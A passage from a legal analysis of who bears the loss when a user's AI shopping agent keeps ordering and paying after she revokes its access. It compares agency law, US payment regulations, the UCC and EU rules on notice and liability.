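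The check on a token is also narrow. In an example from *How to Count AIs* (2026), the messaging service Slack verifies the token of whoever logs in as "Clara", an employee, and needs no other information about her. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, makes a related point about permissions. A record that a user allowed an agent to spend up to $500 on office supplies does not settle whether the agent may use an unfamiliar merchant, pay for fast delivery or accept a costlier substitute.

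Dana's original approval seems to have been a manifestation, at least to a merchant that learned of it and knew that it covered purchases. The token's acceptance at 14:12 does not seem to have been a new one. By then she had been trying to stop the agent for 12 minutes, and the successful check showed only that the signature was valid and the token's hour had not run out. That is relevant to whether the merchant's belief was reasonable, but it can't take the place of a manifestation by Dana. American courts do not appear to have decided this question for AI agents' tokens.

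(If a court treats the software as Dana's tool and the order as her own act, the merchant doesn't need apparent authority at all.)

### When the merchant issued the credential

Suppose Dana had linked the agent to her account with the merchant, and the merchant ran its own authorization server. At 14:00 she removes the agent from the list of connected applications on the merchant's website. The merchant's server records the change, but the machines that take orders don't check that record until 14:30, so the $600 order goes through.

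The merchant should lose. Dana's message entered a system that the merchant had set up to receive such messages, which counts as receipt under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act even if no employee saw it. From then on, the merchant could not reasonably believe that the agent was still acting for her. The token worked only because one part of the merchant's business had not informed another, and nobody else could have fixed that.

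The merchant might ask for time to spread the news internally, but a 12-minute delay is no easier to defend for a merchant than for a platform.

A revocation request from the platform is more ambiguous than one from Dana. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard request for an application that no longer needs its token, perhaps because the user has logged out. The merchant could therefore say it learned only that one token was no longer needed, not that Dana had dismissed the agent. That would be a good answer if the agent returned with a new token that Dana had since approved, but a poor one if it returned with the same token.

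A message can end a merchant's protection even if it leaves some doubt. In *Truck Crane Service Co. v. Barr-Nelson*, which Kleinberger describes, the president of a building company wrote to a supplier to deny that the company owed it money. The supplier then telephoned a vice president, who admitted the debt and signed a guarantee without authority. The court held that the president's letter had put the supplier on inquiry, so it could not simply rely on the vice president. A merchant that receives a revocation at 14:00 and an order on the revoked token at 14:12 has a similar reason to ask Dana what she wants.

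The result is less certain under California's statute, because a merchant could argue that nobody at the business had actual knowledge of an unread message. Another section of the same code may help Dana if the merchant used an outside company to run its checkout. Section 2332, reproduced in Justia's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010), treats a business and its agent as both having notice of anything that either has notice of and should, with ordinary care, have told the other. The merchant could therefore have notice of the message even if its contractor never passed it on. A court would still have to decide whether notice under this section amounts to actual knowledge.

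### When the merchant has only the platform's word

In Dana's case, another company ran the authorization server. The merchant had a signed token and whatever the platform had told it about the agent, but no message from Dana.

Platforms pass different information to merchants depending on the product. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardizes the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by using signed mandates. A merchant that receives a mandate Dana signed herself has a strong case that she is bound, because the mandate is plainly her own statement. Proof that a request comes from a particular platform's agent is much weaker evidence, because it identifies the agent without showing what Dana allowed.

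FBT Gibbons warns that a merchant's argument may rest mostly on signals the platform selected. Those signals bind Dana only if something connects them to her, such as her consent to the platform describing the agent's powers. A platform that simply announces that all its agents are authorized is like the salesman with the brochure. Dana's merchant has a better connection to her because it had taken orders from her agent before. If she paid for those orders, the merchant could probably hold her to the $600.

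Suppose, though, that the merchant could have looked up the token's current status at 14:12 and did not. The law lets outsiders assume that an agent's authority continues, which favors the merchant. Kleinberger explains that a duty to inquire arises when the principal's statement is ambiguous or the agent does something odd. An ordinary order from a returning customer involves neither. But the assumption of continuing authority developed when checking meant finding the principal and asking, whereas a status query may take a tenth of a second. A court that asks what a careful merchant would do can hardly ignore how quick the check has become.

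For now, a merchant that accepts an ordinary $600 order without checking whether the agent's credential has been revoked can probably still rely on the agent's apparent authority. That would change if checking became normal practice, because skipping the check would then look careless. It should change sooner for expensive or unusual orders. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that tests whether status information is fresh each time someone relies on a delegation.

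Blycha and colleagues argue that if a contract requires a merchant to verify an agent's credential, a merchant that goes ahead after the check fails will struggle to show reasonable reliance. They add that the contract can make a revocation count as notice from the moment a shared registry records it, and can divide any loss that arises before then. They are promoting their own system for doing this, but the legal point does not depend on their software. They accept that a registry entry would not give notice to people who had not signed such a contract unless legislation provided for it.

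A merchant can check a token's status and still miss its revocation. In the earlier example of a status list, a merchant that followed the recommended caching method would not have seen the revocation until 14:08. If an order had come in at 14:06, the merchant's check would have shown a valid token, and it would have had a good claim against Dana. By 14:12 it would have known about the revocation. A merchant that kept the old list for an hour to reduce downloads would not have known at 14:12, but its claim would be weaker because it chose most of the delay itself. If the status service was down and the merchant accepted the order anyway, the strength of its claim would depend largely on the price and on how easily it could have waited.

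An automated revocation signal is stronger notice than a status page that nobody consulted. A merchant that joins a stream of revocation events designates a system for receiving them. If Dana's event reaches that system at 14:01 in a form it can process, the merchant has received it, even if the order software never reads it. The type of event still matters, because "session revoked" might mean only that Dana had signed out on one device. After receiving that event, the merchant should ask before it treats the agent as dismissed or fills another order.

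### When the merchant sees only a name and a card

An agent can also type Dana's name, address and card number into an ordinary checkout page. The merchant receives no token to look up, so it could not match a revocation signal about the agent to the order. It believes Dana herself is buying.

That belief makes apparent authority hard to establish, because the doctrine requires the merchant to think that somebody is acting on Dana's behalf, and this merchant doesn't know there is an agent. Kleinberger notes that an agent whose principal is entirely hidden can never have apparent authority, because the outsider thinks the agent is acting alone. In Dana's case the agent is hidden and the principal is named, but the merchant still doesn't believe that one party is acting for another. Dana could argue that after 14:00 the platform was using her name without permission, as an impostor would.

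The merchant's simplest reply is that the software was the principal's tool and the order was her act. If the court sees the platform as her agent, the merchant can argue estoppel. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, the principal can be liable if the merchant justifiably changed position to its detriment because it believed the transaction was on her account. She must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or had notice of it and not taken reasonable steps to correct it.

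Dana gave her card details to a program that would use them in her name, which helps the merchant's case. But she also used the platform's stop button, and few consumers would realize that their card number was still in use, so calling her careless seems harsh. What she knew afterwards may matter more. If she called her bank at 14:15 because she had seen the $600 charge, she also knew that a merchant was about to send her goods. If she said nothing to the merchant and it shipped them the next morning, she would have trouble explaining why she had warned only the bank.

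California's statute might make this analysis unnecessary. It protects anyone who deals with an agent in good faith and without knowing of the revocation, and its text does not require the merchant to know it is dealing with an agent.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call the lack of such information the disclosure problem. They are mainly concerned with merchants that cannot tell who the principal is. But a merchant also needs to know that a program is ordering, because otherwise it has no reason to look for a revocation. Platforms may have a motive to hide their agents from merchants that block them. If those merchants then cannot check for a revocation, it is hard to blame them for not doing so.

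### Dana's two sales

The table applies these rules to both orders, assuming that the platform is Dana's agent and that the Restatement governs. The identity of the merchant that took the $250 order at 14:25 matters, but the timeline does not include it.

| What the merchant had | $600 order at 14:12 | $250 order at 14:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's revocation, received by its own server at 14:00 | She can refuse the sale | She can refuse the sale, if it is the same merchant |
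| A valid token and earlier paid orders, with no way to check | The sale probably binds her | Probably binds her if the merchant is the same, but perhaps not if it is new to her |
| The same, plus a revocation signal that arrived at 14:01 | She can probably refuse | She can probably refuse, if the signal reached this merchant |
| Only her name and card details | Uncertain; depends on estoppel | Uncertain; depends on estoppel |

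A new merchant has no earlier paid orders to rely on. Unless Dana's approval reached it in some other form, such as a signed mandate, nothing she did supports its belief that the agent had authority. She might then owe for the earlier, larger order but not for the later one, and the extra 13 minutes would not be the reason. Kleinberger stresses that a court must examine each claim of apparent authority separately, even when the same outsider makes several.

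The time between the orders could matter if one merchant received both. Suppose Dana's agent had ordered once a month for a year and then placed two orders in 13 minutes. The second might be unusual enough that a careful merchant would ask Dana about it, though $250 is not much money and shoppers sometimes place a second order for something they forgot.

Even if the sale is binding, Dana may not lose the full $850, because the merchant may let her cancel before shipment or return the goods under its ordinary policy. If she decides to keep them, she must pay even if the agent had no authority, because accepting them ratifies the purchase. Separate statutes and cases on apparent authority govern how the bank treats the card payment.

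### German law and the unreturned document

Germany's Civil Code has dealt with the same problem since 1900. It protects third parties according to how they learned of the agent's authority. If a principal declares the authority directly to a third party, section 170 keeps it in force toward that party until the principal notifies them that it has ended (Lexmea's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, in German). If the principal instead informs a third party that someone already has authority, or announces it publicly, section 171 keeps the authority in force until the principal withdraws the notice in the same way.

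The letter of authorization in section 172 is the closest analogue to a token. In the English text published by LawEuro, a principal who gives an agent such a letter, which the agent then shows to a third party, is treated as having notified that party directly. The authority remains effective until the agent returns the letter or the principal has it declared invalid. Section 176 allows a public declaration of invalidity, but it takes effect only after a month. Under section 173, these rules do not protect a third party that knows, or ought to know, that the authority has ended.

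If a token counted as such a letter, the 14:12 merchant would win unless it ought to have known of the revocation. That exception raises the same question about live status checks as American law does. The German rules also lead to the same result for a merchant that issued its own credential. Someone who grants authority on the merchant's website can end it by telling the merchant, but not by telling only the platform.

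The comparison holds for the allocation of risk. A principal who gives someone a convincing document takes the risk that it will mislead people until it is out of circulation. Dana did something similar when she approved the token, and she was better placed than the merchant to know that she had changed her mind.

The comparison between a token and a letter of authority fails when the document has to be returned. A fired manager who has given the letter back to the landlord can no longer show it to anyone, but a platform that sends a token back to its issuer can keep a copy that works just as well. The nearest equivalent to returning the letter is the token's expiry. Section 176 fits even worse, because a public notice that takes a month is too slow for a credential that lasts an hour.

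A letter of authorization also tells its reader who may act for whom and comes from the principal, whereas a token comes from an authorization server and may be readable only by the service that checks it. A German court could reasonably refuse to treat a token as a letter of authorization, and the merchant would then have to rely on a notice from Dana or on her earlier conduct.

One Swiss rule gives more weight to what the agent knows. Article 37 of the Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), keeps the principal bound by an agent's acts until the agent learns that the authority has ended, unless the third party already knows. The platform learned of the stop at 14:00, so this article would not help the merchant at 14:12, although other parts of the Swiss code might.

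### Electronic signatures and a fixed moment

Under apparent authority, the cut-off can differ between merchants, because each loses protection when its own belief that the agent has authority becomes unreasonable. European law on electronic signatures sets one cut-off for everyone who relies on a qualified certificate, which a supervised provider issues to link a signature to a person. Under Article 24 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, a provider that decides to revoke a certificate must publish the revocation promptly, and within 24 hours of receiving the request. The revocation takes effect immediately upon publication. The provider must also give anyone who relies on its certificates free, automated information about their status.

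If the same rule applied to Dana's token, the result would depend on when the provider published the revocation. Publication at 14:10 would put both orders after the revocation, and publication at 14:20 would put only the $250 order after it. The provider could also publish at 13:59 the next day and still be on time, which would put both orders before the revocation. Tying revocation to publication makes its time easy to prove, but the user bears the risk of the provider's delay unless some other rule shifts it.

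The rule suits agents' tokens in one respect, because certificates and self-contained tokens share a weakness: people can verify them without asking the issuer. eIDAS solves this by making current status information easy to get and giving it legal effect. Agent tokens usually lack both, since a merchant may have no right to query the authorization server and no general statute makes an entry on a status list effective against everyone.

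The 24-hour limit is clearly wrong for tokens, most of which would expire long before the deadline. A certificate proves who signed, but the dispute over an agent's order is about what the signer was allowed to do. National contract law still decides whether a sale binds anyone after a certificate stops being valid. Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* contains a stricter rule that might be worth copying. Under it, a revoked certificate can never become valid again, unlike a deleted Google API key.

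European Union law may link certificates more closely to authority. The European Parliament and Council's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024), which amends the earlier regulation, creates digital identity wallets and mentions powers of representation and electronic mandates among their uses. A wallet could in principle hold a statement that a named platform may shop for Dana up to a certain amount. A merchant that checked the statement would learn about the platform's authority as well as its access.

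UNCITRAL's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures divides the duties among three parties and sets no deadline. Like UNCITRAL's later model law on automated contracts, it applies only where a legislature has enacted it.

- Under Article 8, the signatory must take reasonable care to prevent unauthorized use of the signing key. If the signatory knows that someone else may have got hold of it, they must tell the people likely to rely on the signature without undue delay.
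- Under Article 9, a certification provider that offers a revocation service must make sure that it works in good time.
- Under Article 11, the relying party bears the legal consequences if it fails to take reasonable steps to verify the signature, including whether the certificate has been revoked.

Of these laws, Article 11 most clearly covers a merchant that could have checked the credential's status but did not. In Dana's case, the article would count against the merchant if a status list was available at 14:12. But it does not specify the "legal consequences", so a court would have to decide from other law whether the sale failed.

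Article 8 is harder to apply to an AI agent. It requires a warning when a signing key may be compromised, such as after a theft, but Dana's agent got its credentials with her consent and kept them after she withdrew that consent. The Model Law also defines the signatory as the person who holds the signing key, whether for themselves or for someone they represent. If Dana's platform held the key, the platform, not Dana, would be the signatory and have the duty to warn merchants.

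## Who pays when the agent moves money during the lag?

Payment law has its own tests of authorization, separate from those for the sale contract, and most of them depend on what the bank knew. Dana's bank may have to refund a payment even though she still owes the seller for the goods, or it may refuse a refund even though she can reject the sale. Dana paid for both orders with her debit card details, so the American rules for consumer accounts apply first.

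### Debit cards and the 14:15 call

Regulation E implements the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, which defines the regulation's main terms, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If the definition ended there, Dana would have a good claim to the $600, because the definition does not mention apparent authority and, if the platform is her agent, its actual authority ended at 14:00.

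However, the definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has notified the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An access device is a card, a code or any other means of starting a transfer from the consumer's account. Under the official comment, if someone such as a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers until she tells the bank to stop honoring that person's transfers.

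Dana's card details are an access device. She gave them to the platform, and revoking a refresh token at 14:00 did not take them back. She sent her stop command only to the platform, so the bank had no notice of it at 14:12, and Dana bears the $600. By 14:25 she had called the bank, so the $250 payment is unauthorized if she received no benefit from it, and the bank must then restore the money.

Dana would have paid much less if a thief had stolen her card at 14:00 and made the same two payments. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains that a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50, and only for transfers made before the report. Dana would have paid $50 and the bank $800. The cap does not apply to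 the agent's $600 payment because it covers only unauthorized transfers, and under the exception the payment does not count as unauthorized.

The contrast is odd, since banks cannot charge consumers more for being careless. As Benton explains, the cap still protects a consumer who wrote her PIN on a stolen card. Dana, who pressed the button the platform gave her, owes 12 times as much. The exception makes more sense for a co-worker, because the consumer can find that person and ask for the card back.

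The $600 payment may still have been pending when Dana called, because money often leaves an account some time after a shop requests it. But the agent initiated the transfer at 14:12, and the bank would probably answer that her notice came three minutes late. The exception does not expressly require notice before the transfer begins, so Dana has an argument for the $600, but a weak one.

### When notice to the bank takes effect

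Under section 1005.6(b)(5) of Regulation E, a consumer has given notice once she has taken the "steps reasonably necessary" to provide the bank with the relevant information, whether or not any particular employee receives it. She can give notice in person, by telephone or in writing, and written notice takes effect when she mails it. According to the CFPB, notice also counts outside business hours, though a bank does not have to keep its telephone lines open all night.

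These rules could move the cut-off in either direction. If Dana had mailed a letter at 14:05, the notice would have taken effect before the $600 payment and the bank would have borne the whole $850, even though it might not have opened the letter for days. If she had dialed at 14:15 but waited on hold until 14:30, the $250 payment would have happened while she waited. She would not yet have told the bank anything, but she would have been doing what it asks customers to do, and a court could reasonably decide that this was enough. A recorded message at 14:16 would be a much clearer case.

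The notice must also withdraw the agent's permission. "My shopping agent may no longer use this card" plainly does so, but a complaint about the price of the first order does not. The bank may not be able to tell the agent's payments from Dana's, so it will probably cancel the card and issue a new number. If it leaves the card active, it bears the risk of any further payments by the agent.

Section 1005.6(b)(5) may not govern a customer's notice withdrawing an agent's permission. It belongs to a section on liability for unauthorized transfers, while that kind of notice appears in the definitions, which have no timing rule. A bank could argue that this notice differs from a theft report because it makes later transfers unauthorized, whereas a customer reporting a theft describes transfers that already are.

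Both provisions concern notice to the financial institution, so the better reading applies the same timing to each. A customer might report a stolen card and dismiss an agent in the same call, and it would be strange for the two notices to take effect at different times.

The question matters more if the platform contacts the bank itself. Benton notes that a third party can give notice on a consumer's behalf under section 1005.6, though the bank may ask for documents showing that the third party acts for the consumer. If that rule also covers withdrawing permission, a platform could protect its users by forwarding every stop command to their banks. If Dana's platform had done so at 14:01, the bank would then have borne the $600 as well.

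Under section 1005.6, a bank can also have constructive notice, which means the law treats it as notified once it learns of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorized transfer has occurred or may occur. A bank that subscribed to revocation events might therefore have notice even if nobody called it. The bank would reply that the exception for a card the consumer gave away refers to notice from the consumer. That is a fair reading of the words, but it would let a bank ignore a signal it had arranged to receive.

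### An AI agent is not a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation or partnership, and software is neither. Dana might therefore argue that the exception does not apply to her, because she gave her card details to software, not a person.

That argument could cost Dana the $250 as well as the $600. A transfer is unauthorized only if it comes from a person other than the consumer. If the software is not a person and nobody else initiated the payments, the only person left is Dana, and her call at 14:15 could not make her own transfers unauthorized.

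Treating the platform as the person avoids this result. The platform is an organization, it stored the card details, and its machines sent the payments. It fits both the definition and the exception, so the loss still shifts at 14:15. The bank would owe Dana both amounts if the platform counted as the person who paid but the software counted as the recipient of her card details. A court is unlikely to accept that combination, because she entered the details on the platform's website.

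The problem is harder for people who run an agent on their own computers, as Summer Yue did, because there may be no company that holds the card details or sends the payment. A bank could then describe every payment as the customer's own, even those made after she called to have the card blocked. That defense would look bad if the bank had ignored her request, and she might have a claim under her account agreement, but she might not have one under Regulation E.

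Commentators disagree about how settled this question is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the American law firm Goodwin, treats disputes between a user and a bank as largely settled. According to the summary, users who share their credentials with a person or an AI are liable for the resulting payments unless the bank had notice of a revocation or broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), it asks whether a consumer who lets an AI agent use an account has "provided" an access device in the relevant sense. The association's doubt deserves some weight because it represents banks, which would gain if the answer were yes.

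### Payments that benefit the consumer

Dana must also show that she received no benefit from the $250 payment. If she keeps the goods, she has benefited and cannot expect a refund from the bank. If she sends the parcel back unopened, or the agent had it delivered to a stranger, she has a good claim. The definition does not specify when to judge the benefit. A bank might argue that Dana benefited as soon as the merchant shipped the goods to her, but that argument is weak if she didn't want the parcel and has to repack it.

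Even a small payment to the cardholder can count as a benefit, at least under the similar wording for credit cards. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut decision in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court did not let him claim unauthorized use, even though another person may have made the charges. If courts applied this reasoning to AI agents, a bank might argue that Dana benefited from a discount the platform gave her for storing her card. That would stretch the text of Regulation E, which concerns benefit from the transfer, not from the arrangement that made it possible.

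If the sale contract binds Dana, the $250 payment discharged a debt, and the bank could argue that she benefited from it. A refund from the bank would not cancel the debt, so the merchant could still ask her for the price. Returning the goods to the merchant for a refund is safer for her than relying on the bank alone.

### Credit cards and the card that stays in use

Under the federal Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use before she notifies the issuer, and nothing for unauthorized use afterwards. Use is unauthorized only if the user lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority depends partly on what the merchant believed, so the merchant's belief, which Regulation E leaves out, can decide a dispute between Dana and her card issuer.

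Long before AI shopping agents existed, American courts decided who pays when separated couples share credit accounts. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of Utah's *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983). Betty Jones had asked the bank to issue cards in her name and her husband's. In November 1977 she wrote to the bank that she would no longer honor his charges. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards back, but both spouses kept using them. She handed hers over the following March, after a bank employee visited her at work, when the balance was $2,685.70. In a companion case, Gloria Harlan had asked her bank to close her account or deny her husband further credit, and he apparently kept charging purchases.

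The court held both women liable by three votes to two. It reasoned that a card with the husband's name and signature indicated to merchants that he could use the account, so he had apparent authority. The $50 cap applied only to unauthorized use, and a letter to the bank could not make his use unauthorized. Liability then depended on the card agreements, which the majority read as requiring the return of every card. The majority thought a cardholder could protect herself by surrendering the cards and closing the account.

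Justice Durham's dissent looks stronger today than the majority opinion. She argued that whatever the merchants believed, the bank could not believe the husbands still had authority, because their wives had told it they did not. The bank could also refuse the charges, issue a new number and warn merchants, while a wife might have no way to get a card back from a husband she could not find. Durham also disagreed with the majority's reading of the agreements. In her view, they allowed a customer to close an account by returning the cards, but notice alone ended liability for unauthorized use.

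The dissent relied on a contrary federal decision. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Shell Oil to stop holding cardholders liable for charges that a formerly authorized user made after the cardholder had told Shell that the permission was over. Shell had been telling customers that they remained liable until the cards were returned. The official commentary on Regulation Z has since adopted the Commission's position. It says that a cardholder who gave someone a card is liable for that person's charges unless she has notified the issuer that the person may no longer use it.

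Two years after *Walker*, the Court of Appeals of Kentucky followed it on less sympathetic facts in *Oclander v. First National Bank of Louisville* (1985). Monica Oclander told her bank that she had separated from her husband, and the bank blocked the account. She then wrote that she had destroyed one of the two cards and kept the other, so the bank lifted the block. Her husband still had a card and used it in Spain. The court upheld a judgment against her for $11,319.43 on an account with a $400 credit limit.

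*Oclander* supports *Walker* less than it first appears to. The bank had acted on the original notice, and the court accepted that the block would have stayed in place if the customer had accurately described who held the cards. Dana's case would be most similar if, at 14:20, she had told her issuer without checking that the platform had deleted her card details, and had asked the issuer to reactivate the card. If the platform had kept a copy, she would have trouble blaming the issuer for the $250.

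*Walker* fits AI agents badly because a platform, unlike a husband returning a plastic card, can return a card number and keep a copy. If Dana's liability ended only when the card was returned, she might never be able to end it. The majority advised surrendering the card, but here the number would have to be cancelled, which the issuer does after she calls. Under the federal commentary, her notice at 14:15 should be enough to make the issuer bear the $250, whichever merchant took the order.

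The $600 payment is more uncertain, and the answer depends on what the merchant saw. If the merchant knew it was dealing with Dana's agent and had filled earlier orders that she paid for, the agent probably had apparent authority at 14:12. She would owe the $600. If the agent simply typed in her name and card number, the merchant thought Dana was buying and had no belief about an agent's authority. The use could then be unauthorized from 14:00, and Dana would owe only $50 of the $600. (This assumes that a court treats the platform as the person who used the card. If it treats the software as Dana's tool, she used the card herself.)

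A credit card also lets Dana dispute the purchase without arguing about the agent's authority. According to Goodwin, federal law lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Dana could refuse the parcel and dispute the charge. The issuer would have to investigate. If her claim held up, it would have to credit her account, and the merchant would usually bear the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that customers may use this procedure when they merely regret what an agent chose. A cardholder who ordered the agent to stop before it bought anything has a better reason to dispute the charge than regret.

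### Business payments and wire transfers

Regulation E protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A company's payment orders and most wire transfers, even those from a consumer's account, fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* excludes payments over Fedwire, the central bank's wire network, from the regulation. If Dana's agent had sent a wire at 14:25 instead of using her card, she could not have relied on Regulation E to recover the $250.

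Article 4A gives strong protection to a bank that properly checks its customer's orders. Under section 4A-202, a payment order binds a customer that authorized it or that agency law makes responsible for it. Goodwin explains that a bank and its customer can also agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a signature made with a secret key. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it and agency law wouldn't make the customer responsible. A bank can therefore rely on an agent's working key more than a merchant can rely on an agent's working token, because the merchant still has to trace the agent's authority to something the principal did.

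The customer can restrict which orders the bank may accept, for example by instructing it in writing to refuse any signed with the agent's key. But section 4A-202 requires the bank to follow the instruction only if it gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order. Section 4A-211 sets a similar test for cancelling an order the customer has already sent. Once the bank has accepted an order, the customer usually needs the bank's agreement to cancel it.

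Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent pay its suppliers by sending signed orders to its bank. The owner presses stop on the agent platform at 14:00 and emails the bank at 14:15. The agent sends orders for $40,000 at 14:12 and again at 14:25. If the bank carries out orders within seconds, the email is too late for the 14:12 order. It is in time for the 14:25 order only if ten minutes gave the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. That is probably too short for an email to a general address and plenty for an instruction submitted through the bank's own page for disabling keys. If the bank holds orders until 16:00 and sends them together, the email should stop both.

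Under Regulation E, the bank bears the loss once a consumer calls, even if it needs an hour to block the card. Under Article 4A, however, a company bears the loss for as long as a bank would reasonably need to disable the key. If a bank takes 23 minutes and others take seconds, the company should not bear the loss for all 23 minutes, but the statute does not define a reasonable time.

Under section 4A-203, a customer can avoid liability for an unauthorized order by proving that the order came neither from someone the customer had trusted with its payments nor from someone who got access through a source the customer controlled. This protects a customer when an outsider breaks into the bank's own systems, but it is unlikely to help the furniture maker, which connected the agent itself. If a customer avoids liability, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the payment with interest, though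 the customer can lose the interest by taking too long to report the problem.

### The European Union

The second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, still governs these payments in the European Union. Under Articles 69 to 74, a customer who learns that someone has stolen or misused a card must tell the bank without undue delay, and the bank must then prevent all further use. The customer can bear up to €50 of the losses before notice, or all of them if the customer committed fraud, intentionally breached their duties or was grossly negligent. The bank bears losses after notice unless the customer acted fraudulently.

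A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules and keeps most of their structure. In the final compromise text from April, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Articles 52 to 56 and 60 correspond to Articles 69 to 74 of PSD2. The regulation is not yet law, so the article numbers may change. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, and its *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November does not list the regulation among the session's main votes.

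In Europe, Article 49 of the compromise text treats a payment as authorized only if the payer has consented to it, and a payment that a third party makes without that consent as unauthorized. PSD2 also requires consent. Articles 49 to 60 of the compromise text contain nothing like Regulation E's exception for a card that the customer gave away. If Dana lived in Lyon and her agent had paid €600 and €250 at the same times, she could argue that her consent ended at 14:00 and that both payments were unauthorized.

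Her bank would reply that customers give consent in the form they have agreed with the bank, and that it received consent to the €600 payment in that form. Article 49 lets a payer withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable, but it does not specify whether a message to an agent platform is enough to do so for a card payment, so it is unclear whether she had withdrawn consent to the €600 payment.

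Even if that payment was unauthorized, Dana might have to bear some or all of the loss. Article 52 requires customers to follow the bank's terms and take reasonable steps to protect their security credentials. If those terms forbade sharing card details with software, the bank could accuse her of gross negligence and refuse a refund.

She may avoid the loss under the rules on strong customer authentication, a check that combines two kinds of proof, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. Under Article 60, a payer who did not act fraudulently bears no loss from an unauthorized payment if the bank failed to require the check when it should have, or if her bank or the merchant's bank used an exemption from it. An agent that pays while its user is away from her phone will probably often depend on an exemption. In that case, the banks or the merchant would bear the €600 loss, provided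 that the payment was unauthorized.

The €250 payment is easier, because Dana had notified her bank ten minutes earlier. Article 60 protects her from losses after notice if the card was lost, stolen or "misappropriated". The platform obtained her card details honestly, but continuing to use them after she withdrew permission looks like misappropriation. The bank would normally have to refund her by the end of the next business day. Unlike Article 4A, the regulation does not give the bank a reasonable time to act on her notice before it becomes liable for the loss.

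A stop command to the platform would have more effect if the platform were a licensed payment initiation service, a business that sends payment orders to a customer's bank at the customer's request. The customer consents directly to that service and can withdraw her consent before a payment becomes irrevocable. Article 49 forbids the bank from verifying that consent, so the bank cannot insist that she should have told it first. Dana's stop at 14:00 would probably make both payments unauthorized. Her bank would then refund €850, and the platform, if liable for the payments, would have to compensate the bank.

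The compromise text would also limit what an agent could spend during the lag. Article 51 lets customers set a spending limit for each means of payment, and the bank must refuse any order above it. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has changed that delay or opted out. If an agent raised Dana's limit at 14:05, it normally couldn't use the increase until 18:05, long after her access token had expired.

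None of these articles mentions AI agents. The law firm Freshfields (2026) noted in May that regulators had given no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggested an analogy with authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The analogy fits a revocation lag poorly, because nobody tricked Dana and she had already tried to prevent the payments.

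### Visa and Mastercard rules

Card networks add rules by contract. According to Goodwin, Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance for payments by AI agents. Visa requires a company that provides such payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records of each transaction.

The requirement to match the user's permission seems to cover revocation. After 14:00 Dana's agent had no permission to spend anything, so a platform that sent a $600 payment at 14:12 apparently failed to enforce her limits. But Goodwin mentions no deadline for acting on a revocation and no rule that shifts the loss at a fixed moment. The law firm recommends that platforms apply any withdrawal before the next transaction, which would have prevented both of Dana's payments, but this advice is not a network rule.

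The platform also owes its duties under Visa's requirements to Visa, not to Dana. Compliance may protect the platform from network fines, but Goodwin points out that users can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the permission they gave. A breach of Visa's rules would be useful evidence in such a claim, but it would not entitle Dana to a refund from her bank.

The networks' better-known zero-liability promise may not help Dana with the $600 either. Benton explains that the networks generally free consumers from liability for unauthorized debit card transactions, with some exclusions, and that a bank that includes this promise in its account agreement must honor it. The promise would remove the $50 she might owe after a theft, but it does not clearly cover a payment by someone she gave the card to, since Regulation E does not treat that payment as unauthorized.

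The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to switch from cards to cheaper payment methods, such as stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It warns that these methods may lack the card networks' protections and that federal consumer law may not cover every crypto payment. A user whose agent pays this way might also have no bank to call about the payment.

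### When the loss shifts

The table applies each set of rules to the same two payments, in dollars or euros. It assumes that the platform counts as the person who made the payments, that the stop command came at 14:00 and that the bank received notice at 14:15. The European rows follow the compromise text. A bank that bears a loss may be able to pass it on to the merchant under the network's dispute rules.

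| Payment method | What shifts the loss from the payer | 600 at 14:12 | 250 at 14:25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer debit card | Notice to the bank | Dana | Bank, if she received no benefit |
| US credit card, merchant knows the agent from earlier paid orders | Notice to the issuer; under *Walker*, return of the card | Dana | Issuer; under *Walker*, probably Dana if the merchant is the same |
| US credit card, merchant sees only Dana's name and card | End of the agent's authority, with a $50 cap until notice to the issuer | Probably the issuer, except for $50 | Issuer, if she received no benefit |
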